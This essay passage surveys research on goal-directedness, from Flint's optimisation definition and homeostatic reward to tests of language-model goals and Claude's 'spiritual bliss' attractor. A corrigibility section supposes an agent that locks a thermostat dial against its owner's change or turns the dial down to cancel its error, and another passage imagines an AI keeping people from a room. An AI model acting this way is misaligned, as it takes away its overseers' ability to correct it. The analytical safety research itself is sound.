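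Flint requires the target set to be smaller than the basin, but *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that size should mean probability rather than the number of configurations. Suppose a basin contains 100 configurations that together turn up by chance 1 per cent of the time, and the target contains 10 that together turn up 90 per cent of the time. Moving from the basin to the target is no achievement, even though the target has a tenth as many configurations. Flint's definition also leaves out some things that people ordinarily call optimisation, such as a program that finds the lowest point of a curve in one go, by algebra, because the program does not recover if somebody changes a number halfway through.

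### From attractors to utility

Flint's definition and the standard model look very different, but it is easy to translate an attractor into the language of utility. The translation uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every nearby path until the system reaches the attractor. For the system with two attractors, dx/dt = x − x³, one such function is

V = x⁴/4 − x²/2

Its rate of change is its slope, x³ − x, times the speed of x, which gives

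dV/dt = −(x − x³)²

A square is never negative, so V falls whenever x is moving. It is 0 at the boundary between the basins and −0.25 at each attractor. If we call −V the system's utility, the system always moves toward higher utility and stops when its utility is 0.25. Flint's program does much the same in steps, because the curve (x² − 2)² has the same shape, with its two low points further apart.

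Every stable attractor that draws in nearby states has a Lyapunov function, so we can describe the marble, the coffee and the heated room as maximising a utility. We learn little from this description because it fits every such system. We find the function by studying where the system goes, and then claim to explain why it goes there by saying that it prefers to.

A system can have more than one Lyapunov function. As coffee cools, the difference between its temperature and the room's shrinks, and so does the square of that difference. Either can serve as a Lyapunov function, but as measures of disutility they can rank risky options differently. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain error of 3 degrees and a coin toss that gives an error of 0 or 5. If disutility is the difference itself, the coin toss is better, because its average is 2.5. If disutility is the square, the certain error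 is better, because its square is 9 and the coin toss averages 12.5. Expected utility theory is largely about choices like this one, and the way the coffee cools doesn't determine which option is better.

A utility function derived from a system's attractors also doesn't imply foresight. Adding a bias of −0.3 to the two-attractor equation changes the utility to −V − 0.3x. The upper attractor then has a utility of about −0.02, and the lower one about 0.57. To move from the upper attractor to the lower one, x would have to pass through a state with a utility of about −0.05. An agent that could plan would accept that small loss, but the system stays at the upper attractor because it only moves in directions that immediately increase utility. Utility explains even less when the attractor is a cycle, such as an animal alternating between drinking and not drinking. The Lyapunov function must be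 constant around the cycle, so it doesn't explain why the animal keeps moving.

### From set points to reward

The translation from set points to rewards is more useful. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an animal's "drive" as the distance of its internal state from a set point. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive. With one variable, a set point of 10 and drive equal to the squared distance, the reward for going from h to h′ is

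(10 − h)² − (10 − h′)²

An animal at 6 that eats two units of food moves to 8 and receives a reward of 16 − 4 = 12. The next two units take it to 10, for a reward of 4, and two more take it to 12, for a reward of −4. If the animal had eaten ten units in a single meal at 6, its reward would have been −20. Reward therefore rises with meal size and then falls, whereas in most earlier models that took hunger into account, a bigger meal was always better.

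With several variables, Keramati and Gutkin raise each distance to a power n, add the results and take the m-th root. If n is 4 and m is 2, this is still the squared distance for an animal with one need, but a second need changes the reward for meeting the first. Water that reduces thirst from 3 to 1 gives a reward of 8 if the animal has no other need, but only about 2.3 if it also has a hunger of 4. Keramati and Gutkin connect this to evidence that hungry animals lose interest in sex and that animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus.

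Their main result is that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps as close to its set point as it can, provided that it discounts the future. If Dₜ is the drive at step t, the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the total reward can increase only if later drives stay small. Without discounting, gains and losses along the way cancel, and the total depends only on the first and last states. An animal that went from 10 to 20 and back would lose 100 and then gain 100, ending with the same total as if it had stayed at 10. With γ = 0.9, the later gain is discounted to 90, so the animal loses 10 overall.

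Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount the future at all. But the argument depends on their choice to reward changes in drive. An animal penalised at every step by an amount equal to its drive would avoid the excursion without discounting.

The theory explains behaviour that a simple thermostat could not produce. In an earlier experiment, other researchers gave animals a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated animals that learned from drive reduction did the same, because warming up at the cue reduced the later deviation from normal temperature.

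Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a bonus, T, to the reward for tasty food. When drive is the squared distance from the set point, an animal already e units above that point gets a reward of T − 1 − 2e for eating one more unit. If T is 5, this reward falls to zero at 2 units above the set point, so the bonus only shifts the point where the animal settles. If drive were the plain distance, the reward for each unit above the set point would stay at T − 1, and with any bonus over 1 the animal would never have a reason to stop.

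### From rewards back to targets

Set points can become rewards, and something close to the reverse also holds. In *Where do goals come from?*, Rolf and Asada (2014) prove that we can approximate any continuous reward as closely as we like by the distance between a situation-dependent goal and the outcome of the action, plus two extra terms. One extra term depends only on the situation and the other only on the action.

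The leftover terms can do a lot of the work. Suppose the reward for an action of size a in situation c is c × a. If c is positive, more is always better and there is nothing to aim at. Yet

ca = −½(c − a)² + ½c² + ½a²

so we could say that the goal is a = c, and that the agent also happens to like large actions. We could equally write

ca = −½(2c − ½a)² + 2c² + ⅛a²

which puts the goal at a = 4c. Rolf and Asada acknowledge that there are infinitely many such rewritings, and they choose the one with the smallest leftovers. They also say that endless improvement is not a goal in the narrow sense, because it specifies no value to reach. Their theorem therefore doesn't abolish the difference between a target and a reward that grows forever, since the growth can simply move into the leftovers.

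The rewriting can still be practical. Rolf and Asada applied it to records of about 1.6 million visits to Yahoo's front page, where the reward was a click on the featured article. Their method treated each visitor as having a goal in a space of a few dimensions, and it chose articles that would have drawn an estimated 2.3 times as many clicks as random choice. But the estimate was already 2.06 times with the leftover term for articles alone, which reflects only that some articles are more popular than others.

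### When active inference maximises reward

In active inference, an agent whose preferences gave food a probability of 0.9 ranked a 0.8 chance of food above guaranteed food, which no reward maximiser would do. When the preferred probability was 0.99, the agent ranked guaranteed food first.

The reason is easier to see if the preferred probability of each outcome is proportional to e^(λR), where R is its reward. The risk of a plan is then

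constant − λ × expected reward − entropy of the predicted outcomes

and the agent wants it to be low. For food with a reward of 1 and no food with a reward of 0, a preference of 0.9 means that λ is about 2.2, and 0.99 means about 4.6. As λ grows, the reward matters more and more, and the entropy hardly counts.

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Lancelot Da Costa and his colleagues work out when active inference agrees exactly with reward maximisation. They assume that the agent prefers only the paths with the most reward, and that it knows the rewards and how the world responds to its actions. An agent using the usual form of active inference then makes the best choice if it plans one step ahead, but not always if it plans further.

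The usual scheme scores each complete sequence of actions, so it can miss a better plan, as the traveller's journey shows. "Bus, then north stop" and "bus, then south stop" each succeed half the time, while walking succeeds 60 per cent of the time, so she walks. No fixed sequence contains the plan "bus, then whichever stop has the bus". A newer, recursive scheme called sophisticated inference works out what the agent would do at each future state. Da Costa and colleagues prove that it can find the best policy for any finite number of steps.

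This agreement holds only when the agent's preferences are so strong that it no longer gives weight to the variety of outcomes. Giving weight to that variety is one way active inference differs from maximising reward.

### Goals that do not translate well

The difference most discussed in AI safety is satiation. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, the standard example of a runaway maximiser, can always use more metal, whereas an agent with a set point eventually has enough, and any more is worse by its own measure. Roland Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that such bounded goals reduce the incentive for extreme behaviour.

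However, an agent with a bounded target may still put unbounded effort into securing it. Suppose an agent has a room at exactly 20 degrees, with a 1 per cent chance that the boiler will fail and leave the room 10 degrees too cold. The expected squared error is 1. A spare boiler reduces the chance to 0.1 per cent and the expected squared error to 0.1, and a third boiler reduces both again. If the agent's goal ignores the cost of boilers, the agent always has a reason to install another. The only reason a real thermostat never does this is that it does not plan.

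Other goals have no target state. A critic of Flint's definition gave the example of wanting to travel as fast as possible, where at any speed the traveller would rather go faster. In practice the car settles at a top speed, which looks like an attractor. But with a stronger engine, a driver who wanted only speed would move to the new maximum, while a car on cruise control at 65 miles an hour would stay at 65. Utility is the more natural description of such goals, because it predicts what happens when the limits change. A system that seems to have a modest target may only have reached the limit of its power.

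Flint's definition also has trouble with goals that preserve the present. Another critic imagined a very capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and which gives up the goal once somebody moves a piece. For the chess set alone, the target is no smaller than the basin, as with the bottle cap, and the set never recovers from a disturbance. But the AI might go to great lengths to stop anyone from entering the room, so anyone who looks for dangerous goals only by watching what a system repairs would miss this one. The standard model can easily represent the goal by giving a reward for every minute until the first move.

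A utility function also has to specify how much each goal matters relative to the others, while attractor dynamics need not. If two variables, x and y, each decay toward zero at their own rate, both x² + y² and x² + 100y² fall along every path. The first function counts errors in x and y as equally bad, and the second counts an error in y as a hundred times worse. The dynamics are consistent with both functions, so they don't determine how much one goal matters relative to the other.

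How a utility function combines objectives also affects how an agent divides its effort between them. Suppose an agent has ten units of effort to divide between two tasks. If utility is the sum of the units spent on each task, spending ten on one is as good as spending five on each. If utility is the sum of their square roots, an even split is better, because it gives 4.5 rather than 3.2. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, suspect that developers train language models with plain sums, and that this makes the models prone to pursue one objective and neglect the rest.

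### Language models with something to keep steady

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can pursue bounded goals over many steps. It used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four text-only tasks. Each model played each task ten times for 100 steps, and could see every earlier observation, action and reward.

Both models largely succeeded at the simplest task, which was to keep one number near a target. At each step, the model chose how much to add, and then the number changed randomly by between −5 and +3. The average change was −1, so adding about 1 per step was enough. The model earned 1 point for every unit it added, but if the number was more than 10 away from the target, it lost 10 points per unit of distance.

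With two such numbers, both models systematically failed. They often began well, then added far too much to one number or stopped correcting one of them. One model added larger and larger amounts at each step.

The other two tasks involved harvesting. In one, a resource grew back to 20 if the model took 5 units per step, but taking all 20 at once left only 1 unit for the next step. One model took too much, though not everything, and the other took too little and often repeated itself needlessly. In the last task, the model could split up to 10 units per step between two totals, and gains shrank as each total grew. Over 100 steps, an even balance earns about 337 points and putting everything into the first total earns about 232, before any penalty for imbalance. Both models frequently put everything into one total. An explicit hint to balance the totals improved their results considerably,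 but some runs still went wrong.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the failures resemble runaway optimisation rather than confusion, but there are reasons to be cautious about this. They identified the patterns by reading the records and report no failure rates, and some runs were successful throughout. Both models were small ones from 2024, and far stronger models have come out since. Mistakes were also hard to correct, because a model could add to a number but never subtract from it. After one addition of 100 units, even a model that made no further mistakes would need about 90 steps to get back within range. This partly explains why models that had gone wrong seldom recovered, although it doesn't explain why a model would keep adding.

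It is also unclear whether the models were maximising anything. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest they may instead have shown "self-imitation drift". A language model predicts text, and after a long record of its own actions, the most likely continuation may be more of the same. If the last few additions were 10, 20 and 40, the pattern continues with 80. Researchers could test between the explanations by stopping a run as it began to go wrong and showing the model only the rules and the present state. A model that was imitating itself should go back to adding sensible amounts, while one that had come to prefer large numbers should not.

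### When the disturbance is a correction

A goal that survives disturbances is useful, but its persistence can be a problem when someone wants to change it. The two-headed flatworm regrows its second head every time someone cuts it off, because cutting doesn't change whatever guides the regrowth. Safety researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. They worry that the persistence that makes a system reliable could also make it resist correction.

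A thermostat compensates for an open window but does not resist a change to its target. If somebody turns the dial from 20 to 15 degrees, the room cools. The thermostat neither predicts nor affects the dial's setting, but a planning agent could do both. Suppose an agent is designed to keep the room at 20 degrees and learns that the owner intends to set the dial to 15. If its current objective assigns a penalty of 25 to each hour at 15 degrees and a penalty of 3 to locking the dial, then locking the dial is the better plan by that objective.

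The calculation is the same whether the agent has a set point or wants as much heat as possible, so satiation alone does not make an agent corrigible. It may still help, because an agent with modest needs has fewer reasons to acquire the means to resist correction. Pihlakas had already linked homeostasis to corrigibility in a 2018 proposal.

A possible remedy is to change the goal from "20 degrees" to "whatever the dial says", so that the agent has no reason to protect the old setting. But if the room is at 15 and the dial at 20, the agent can remove the error by turning the dial down to 15, which takes less energy than heating the room. To prevent this, either the dial has to be out of the agent's reach or the goal has to refer to what the owner wants.

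Flint's comparison of the robot and the tree shows that a system can be robust against accidents in the world and still be easy to redirect through a small change inside it. This combination seems desirable in a machine because its operators can correct it, but a fault or an intruder could redirect it just as easily.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested agents whose goals changed during a task. After a period of working toward an instrumental goal, every agent except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially from the goal it was now meant to pursue, and longer periods led to more drift. The agents strayed more by failing to act than by taking wrong actions. This looks more like inertia than a defence of the old goal, which would presumably have involved action. Agents that had drifted further were also more likely to state the wrong goal when asked.

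## Can an observer tell whether a system has a goal, and which one?

A system's report of its goal is unreliable, as the drifting language models showed. An observer can instead watch what the system does or look inside it, but first has to decide what to record, and that decision can change the answer.

### Ten switches on the wall

Flint's definition of an optimising system compares the size of a basin with the size of the target set inside it. One critic pointed out that anyone can inflate the basin by adding irrelevant variables. A coin lying on a table shows heads or tails and stays as it is, so it optimises nothing. If the description also includes ten spring-loaded switches on the wall that always flick back to "off", the coin and switches together have 2 × 2¹⁰, or 2,048, possible starting states but only two end states. With twenty switches, there are more than two million starting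 states and still only two end states, so the definition counts the coin as part of a powerful optimiser.

Measuring size by probability, the correction already proposed for Flint's definition, removes most of this inflation because the switches are hardly ever on. But someone has to supply the probabilities. Another remedy is to use the simplest adequate description, though two observers may disagree about which one that is.

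A small target set is not enough either. Suppose a program turns any ten-digit number into one of fifty numbers that look random. It converges as reliably as a marble in a bowl, but most people would see no goal in it. If the fifty numbers turned out to be the telephone numbers of the programmer's friends, most people would probably change their minds, although the program would be the same. Another critic of Flint argued that in practice we rely heavily on this kind of judgement. We call a set of end states a target if it strikes us as a natural class, and that depends on what we have seen before.

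The choice of target also determines what counts as a disturbance. If a satellite's target is its orbit, its rocket keeps it on target and drag from the upper atmosphere disturbs it. If the target is wreckage on the ground, drag brings the satellite toward the target and the rocket is the disturbance. The equations of motion fit both descriptions. Most people would choose the first because they know why somebody launched the satellite.

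### Where the starting state goes

Samengo (2017) argues in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that goals appear only once an observer has chosen which variables to track. When many starting states lead to one end state, nobody can work out the start from the end. The system has lost information, and its entropy, which here measures how many states it might be in, has fallen. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the universe never loses information. The information about the start must have gone into variables the observer isn't tracking.

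Her main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, so all the gas ends up on the left. Suppose there are 100 molecules, and we record only which side each is on. The number of possible arrangements then falls from 2¹⁰⁰ at the start to one at the end. Someone watching only the gas could say that it "wants" to shrink. But the demon's memory now holds the 100 bits that record where the molecules began. If we count the demon as part of the system, the entropy hasn't changed and the goal disappears.

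The demon can do this once without using energy if its memory starts blank. To repeat it, the demon has to erase its memory, which takes energy and moves the information into the surroundings as heat. Samengo concludes that any system that keeps reaching its goal must take in order and get rid of disorder, and in this broad sense needs a metabolism even if it isn't alive. Her argument supplies a reason for Heylighen's energy condition that his definition lacked, but only for goals that a system reaches repeatedly.

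Samengo's criterion is so permissive that a marble in a bowl meets it, because friction turns the information about where the marble started into heat. She accepts that an observer can ascribe a goal to anything whose entropy falls, but adds that this isn't always useful. Observers ascribe goals when the source of order is hidden or too complicated to represent. If the demon sometimes stopped working, an observer who knew only that the gas's goal was to shrink would make bad predictions for those periods.

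From this Samengo concludes that purposeful agents "do not exist per se" and that observers construct them. This conclusion goes further than the physics supports. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, but once a reference is chosen, anyone can measure it. Similarly, once an observer has drawn a boundary around the gas, its entropy either falls or doesn't. Samengo's view also has the awkward consequence that observers must be constructed, since they have purposes too. She suggests that a brain constructs its own self much as it constructs other agents, but admits that she can't complete this part of her account.

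### Treating a system as if it had a goal

In Dennett's terms, an observer who predicts a system's behavior from the laws of physics takes the physical stance, and one who treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires takes the intentional stance. He held that we are justified in taking the intentional stance when it helps us predict what the system will do.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) turns part of this idea into mathematics. A theorist knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, and imagines an environment that receives the system's actions and sends back inputs. The environment also produces a success signal, which the system may not be able to see. If the system's behaviour gives the best possible chance of at least one success, the theorist may treat the system as an agent that believes it is in that environment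 and wants that success.

Every system passes this test, because the theorist can always imagine that success is certain whatever the system does, which makes any behaviour optimal. Less trivially, a stone that never moves is the only optimal agent in an imagined world where any movement lowers the chance of success. McGregor and colleagues prove that a goal and a set of beliefs can make a system's behaviour the only optimal one if and only if the system is deterministic. A random choice between two actions can't be the only optimal behaviour, because if it is optimal, either action alone would do just as well.

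A limited memory can change this. Suppose a driver has to turn off at the second of two identical junctions but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns, he leaves too early, and if he never turns, he misses the exit. If he tosses a coin at each junction, he takes the right exit a quarter of the time, which is the best he can do.

The framework also has a strange rule for updating beliefs. Suppose a target is equally likely to be behind either of two curtains, a shot at the right curtain hits half the time, and the shooter never learns whether she has hit. Two shots at the same curtain give her a 37.5 per cent chance of at least one hit, and one shot at each gives her 50 per cent. She should therefore switch curtains after the first shot, as if she thought the target was now more likely to be behind the other one. This belief would be correct if she knew that her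 first shot had missed, but she doesn't know that. McGregor and colleagues prove that a theorist may always attribute beliefs that update as though success had not yet happened, provided nothing limits the system's memory or reasoning. This doesn't always work for a system with limited memory.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) adds a requirement on the system's internal states. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the whole state of the world. For a system to count as solving one, its internal states must change as beliefs about the hidden part should, and its actions must be optimal given those beliefs. This is stricter than a test of behaviour alone, but the theorist still chooses which POMDP to test the system against.

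Any system's behavior can be interpreted in terms of goals, so finding such an interpretation is not evidence that the system has a goal. Under Dennett's rule, the interpretation must also improve predictions.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure this improvement. Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The hypothesis is that the mouse wants the cheese, so its utility U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. An agent with this utility may be more or less competent, so they consider a whole family of agents. Each chooses action d in situation s with probability

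π(d | s) = e^(βU(d, s)) / Σ e^(βU(d′, s))

where the sum runs over the available actions d′. As in the rule for choosing between plans in active inference, a larger β makes the best action more likely, and with β at zero the agent chooses at random. For a single decision with n options, the score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

MEG = max over β of E[log π(d | s) − log(1/n)]

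Here E is the average over what the mouse actually does. The score measures how much better the best agent in the family predicts the mouse's behavior than random guessing does. For several decisions, the terms are added together.

A mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, the difference between the best predictor's average log probability of −0.50 and the −0.69 for guessing. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because always avoiding it is no more likely to be an accident than always going to it.

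The score measures the amount of evidence for a goal, so it grows with the number of decisions. Over ten separate trials, the 80 per cent mouse scores 1.9, more than a perfect mouse scores in one trial. The score is always zero for anything that the system's decisions can't affect, so the coin scores zero for the switches on the wall.

An observer has to supply a good deal before calculating MEG:

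- which variables are the system's decisions
- which variables the goal might concern, and which utility functions to consider
- a record of what the system does in each situation
- in practice, a way to run other policies in the same environment.

The second choice matters most. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. But an observer who leaves out the variable that the system's goal is about may get a misleadingly low score.

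MEG can also fail to distinguish similar goals. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region at the edge of a grid without falling off a cliff. When the region was larger, the score for the true goal fell, because reaching it was easier and gave less evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, but that goal was narrower than the true one. The agent always went to the nearest squares of the region, so it behaved as if it wanted only those. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect next week only through tomorrow, it scores at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. A high score for a goal about tomorrow may therefore reflect only a means to a goal about next week.

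MEG also differs from Dennett's rule in that it compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing, rather than with the best physical prediction. If we treat the direction a marble rolls in a bowl as its decision, the marble gets the maximum score for having the goal of reaching the bottom. But anyone who knows about gravity can predict its direction equally well without mentioning a goal.

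### The case against an objective measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise both behavioural measures, such as MEG, and attempts to find goals inside a system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to behavioural measures are about extreme cases. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that is looking for cheese behaves like one that is wandering about. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random behaviour is again as good as any other. MEG is zero in these cases, which is reasonable for a measure of evidence, because the mouse's behaviour gives no evidence of a goal. An experimenter can look for that evidence by putting the cheese back. Rajcic and Søgaard say that such problems could easily be addressed.

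Their objection about detail is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, only the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. The experimenter can swap the cheese, remove the protein or feed the mouse first, and each test rules out some of these goals. No finite series of tests will rule out all but one, so the result should be a range of goals that fit the evidence. The same limit applies to almost any scientific hypothesis, and it doesn't make the tests less objective.

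They also describe two mice that compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects, and the calculation quickly becomes too large. This is a good reason not to trust a single-agent measure when several agents interact. The mice may still have definite goals, though, and an experimenter could test each mouse alone.

Looking inside the system raises different objections. Two systems may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a method that finds the goal in one may miss it in the other. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse could find its cheese by looking for something yellow, with nothing in its brain that represents cheese.

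To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained a separate program to identify a network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but it did no better than chance. However, each task was to sort a different set of points into two groups, which is hardly a goal in any sense used in this literature. The program also used only the weights, not the networks' activity while they sorted points. An observer could have told the networks apart by giving them points to sort. The experiment shows that one way of reading goals from networks fails, but it does not rule out that networks encode goals.

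Rajcic and Søgaard's strongest point is that every measure describes the fit between a system and a particular model of it. Like Samengo's argument, this shows that a result is incomplete until we know the boundary, the variables and the candidate goals, but two researchers who agree on these should still get the same number. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, but they would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations with many agents.

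### Tests on language models

A system may miss its goal because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the ratio

(actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

A ratio of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, even if these are poor.

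In one task, a model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. For an 8-centimetre block, the typical error is 0.8 centimetres after one measurement and 0.2 after averaging sixteen. To find out what each model could do, Everitt and colleagues also asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They used its errors on this easier task to simulate the towers it would have built if it had measured just as carefully. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 17 and the model's own 16.5, the ratio would be 1.5/2, or 0.75.

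Eight models were tested in March and April 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. A common failure was to take too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat. Far more capable models have since replaced all eight, so the ranking is out of date. The method is still usable, but the tester must already know the goal, so it can't discover a goal that nobody gave the model.

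In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) study both a model's behaviour and its internal representations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to navigate to a goal square in grids it could see in full. In open grids every move was optimal, but in dense mazes only 67 per cent were. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just following habits such as "go right".

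In grids where the model needed a key to open a door, it collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were toward it. In a grid with two equally short paths, the model took the one with a useless key 67 per cent of the time. Perhaps it had learned from descriptions of games that keys are worth having. An observer who saw only the grids with doors could not have told whether the key was a goal in itself.

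Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction identified up to about 75 per cent of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, but showed the walls only roughly. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one, so these moves may have been sensible choices based on a faulty map.

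Luck may account for part of that figure. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal, so a wrong move has a fair chance of fitting an inaccurate map. The share was indeed highest in fairly open grids, at 88 per cent, and lowest in mazes, at 37 per cent. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the map. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choice of move changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Even if the map does guide the model's moves, that would show only that the model represents where the goal square is. It presumably also represents where the walls are, to some extent, without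 having the goal of reaching them.

### Claude talking to Claude

In these tests the researchers chose the goal, but in May 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, described an end state that nobody had asked for. In a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic wrote that two copies of Claude Opus 4 left to talk to each other tended to drift toward spiritual themes, and called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. As *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises it, in over 90 per cent of such conversations the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with very few words.

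Models other than Claude also do this. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts conversations into six phases, the last two of which are spiritual and symbolic. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these phases within the first half of a conversation and stayed there. Other conversations never reached them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the conversations, including its own.

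One proposed explanation, which doesn't assume a goal, is that each copy replies in a slightly more intense version of the other's positive tone. If every reply were 10 per cent more intense than the last message, the twentieth reply would be nearly seven times as intense as the opening message.

Whether the end state is an attractor depends on how we describe the system, as it did with the coin. If we record every word of a conversation, it never returns to an earlier state, because the transcript keeps growing. Researchers have to replace the transcript with something simpler, such as a phase or a set of numbers that represents the meaning of each reply.

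Ko and Geiping compared debates on 20 controversial topics by representing each reply as 384 numbers. When both debaters were copies of the same model, the debates began in much the same region and ended in regions that differed between models. Repeated debates returned to similar regions, and models still ended up in separate regions without assigned sides. These two results are better evidence of separate basins than Ko and Geiping's score for how well each model's region is separated from its nearest neighbour. They take it as evidence that every model scored above 1, but the score can never be below 1, because it divides the average squared distance between two groups of end points by the spread of one group, and that distance already includes the spread of both. Two identical groups would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

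They also paired different models. A model scored 0 if it ended where it would have ended with a copy of itself, and 1 if it moved all the way to its partner's usual end point. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Claude's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. In a structured debate, then, this Claude model stood out for commentary rather than bliss, which suggests that the end state depends on the setting as well as the model.

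*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) uses the word "attractor" more loosely. When prompted to attend to their own processing, GPT, Claude and Gemini models claimed subjective experience in similar terms. However, this similarity may last only as long as the prompt supports it. The drift in Claude's conversations is more interesting because Claude's instructions were minimal and open-ended.

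### What would show a goal?

Even a well-established attractor would show only that a system tends toward some state, as hot coffee tends toward room temperature. To show that Claude has spiritual conversation as a goal, researchers would need cases where pursuing that goal would lead to different behaviour than drifting toward it.

An observer could start by replacing one copy with a partner that talks only about cooking. If the drift comes from two copies amplifying each other, it should stop, whereas a model with a goal should keep trying to change the subject. Ko and Geiping's mixed debates come close to this test, but a model with strong habits and no goal would also influence its partner. It would help to bring back the second copy after a while and see whether the conversation returns to its old course from wherever it had got to.

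A deadline would be a more informative test. Under the least-effort rule for reaching a target on time, a system moves faster when it has less time left. If researchers told two copies that they had only five turns, copies steering toward an end should get there sooner, while drifting copies should not get as far. Researchers could also forbid the usual spiritual vocabulary and see whether the models found another way to the same themes.

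An obstacle would test how strongly the model pursues the end state. Suppose two copies had to solve a puzzle before they could continue their conversation. We could then use Everitt and colleagues' ratio to check whether they used their full ability to solve it. Copies that only drift toward the end state would have no particular reason to solve the puzzle well, though they might do so because someone set it.

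All these results should be compared with a simple baseline, such as a program that predicts each reply by slightly intensifying the last. If the baseline predicts the conversations as well as the supposed goal does, Dennett's rule gives no reason to mention a goal.

Finally, researchers could look for a part of the model that sets where the conversation ends up, as the dial on a thermostat sets the temperature. If changing that part made two copies drift just as reliably toward football instead, it would be a good candidate for a stored goal. But the part might equally store favourite topics, so the evidence for a goal would be stronger if the altered copies also moved toward football faster when they had only five turns left.
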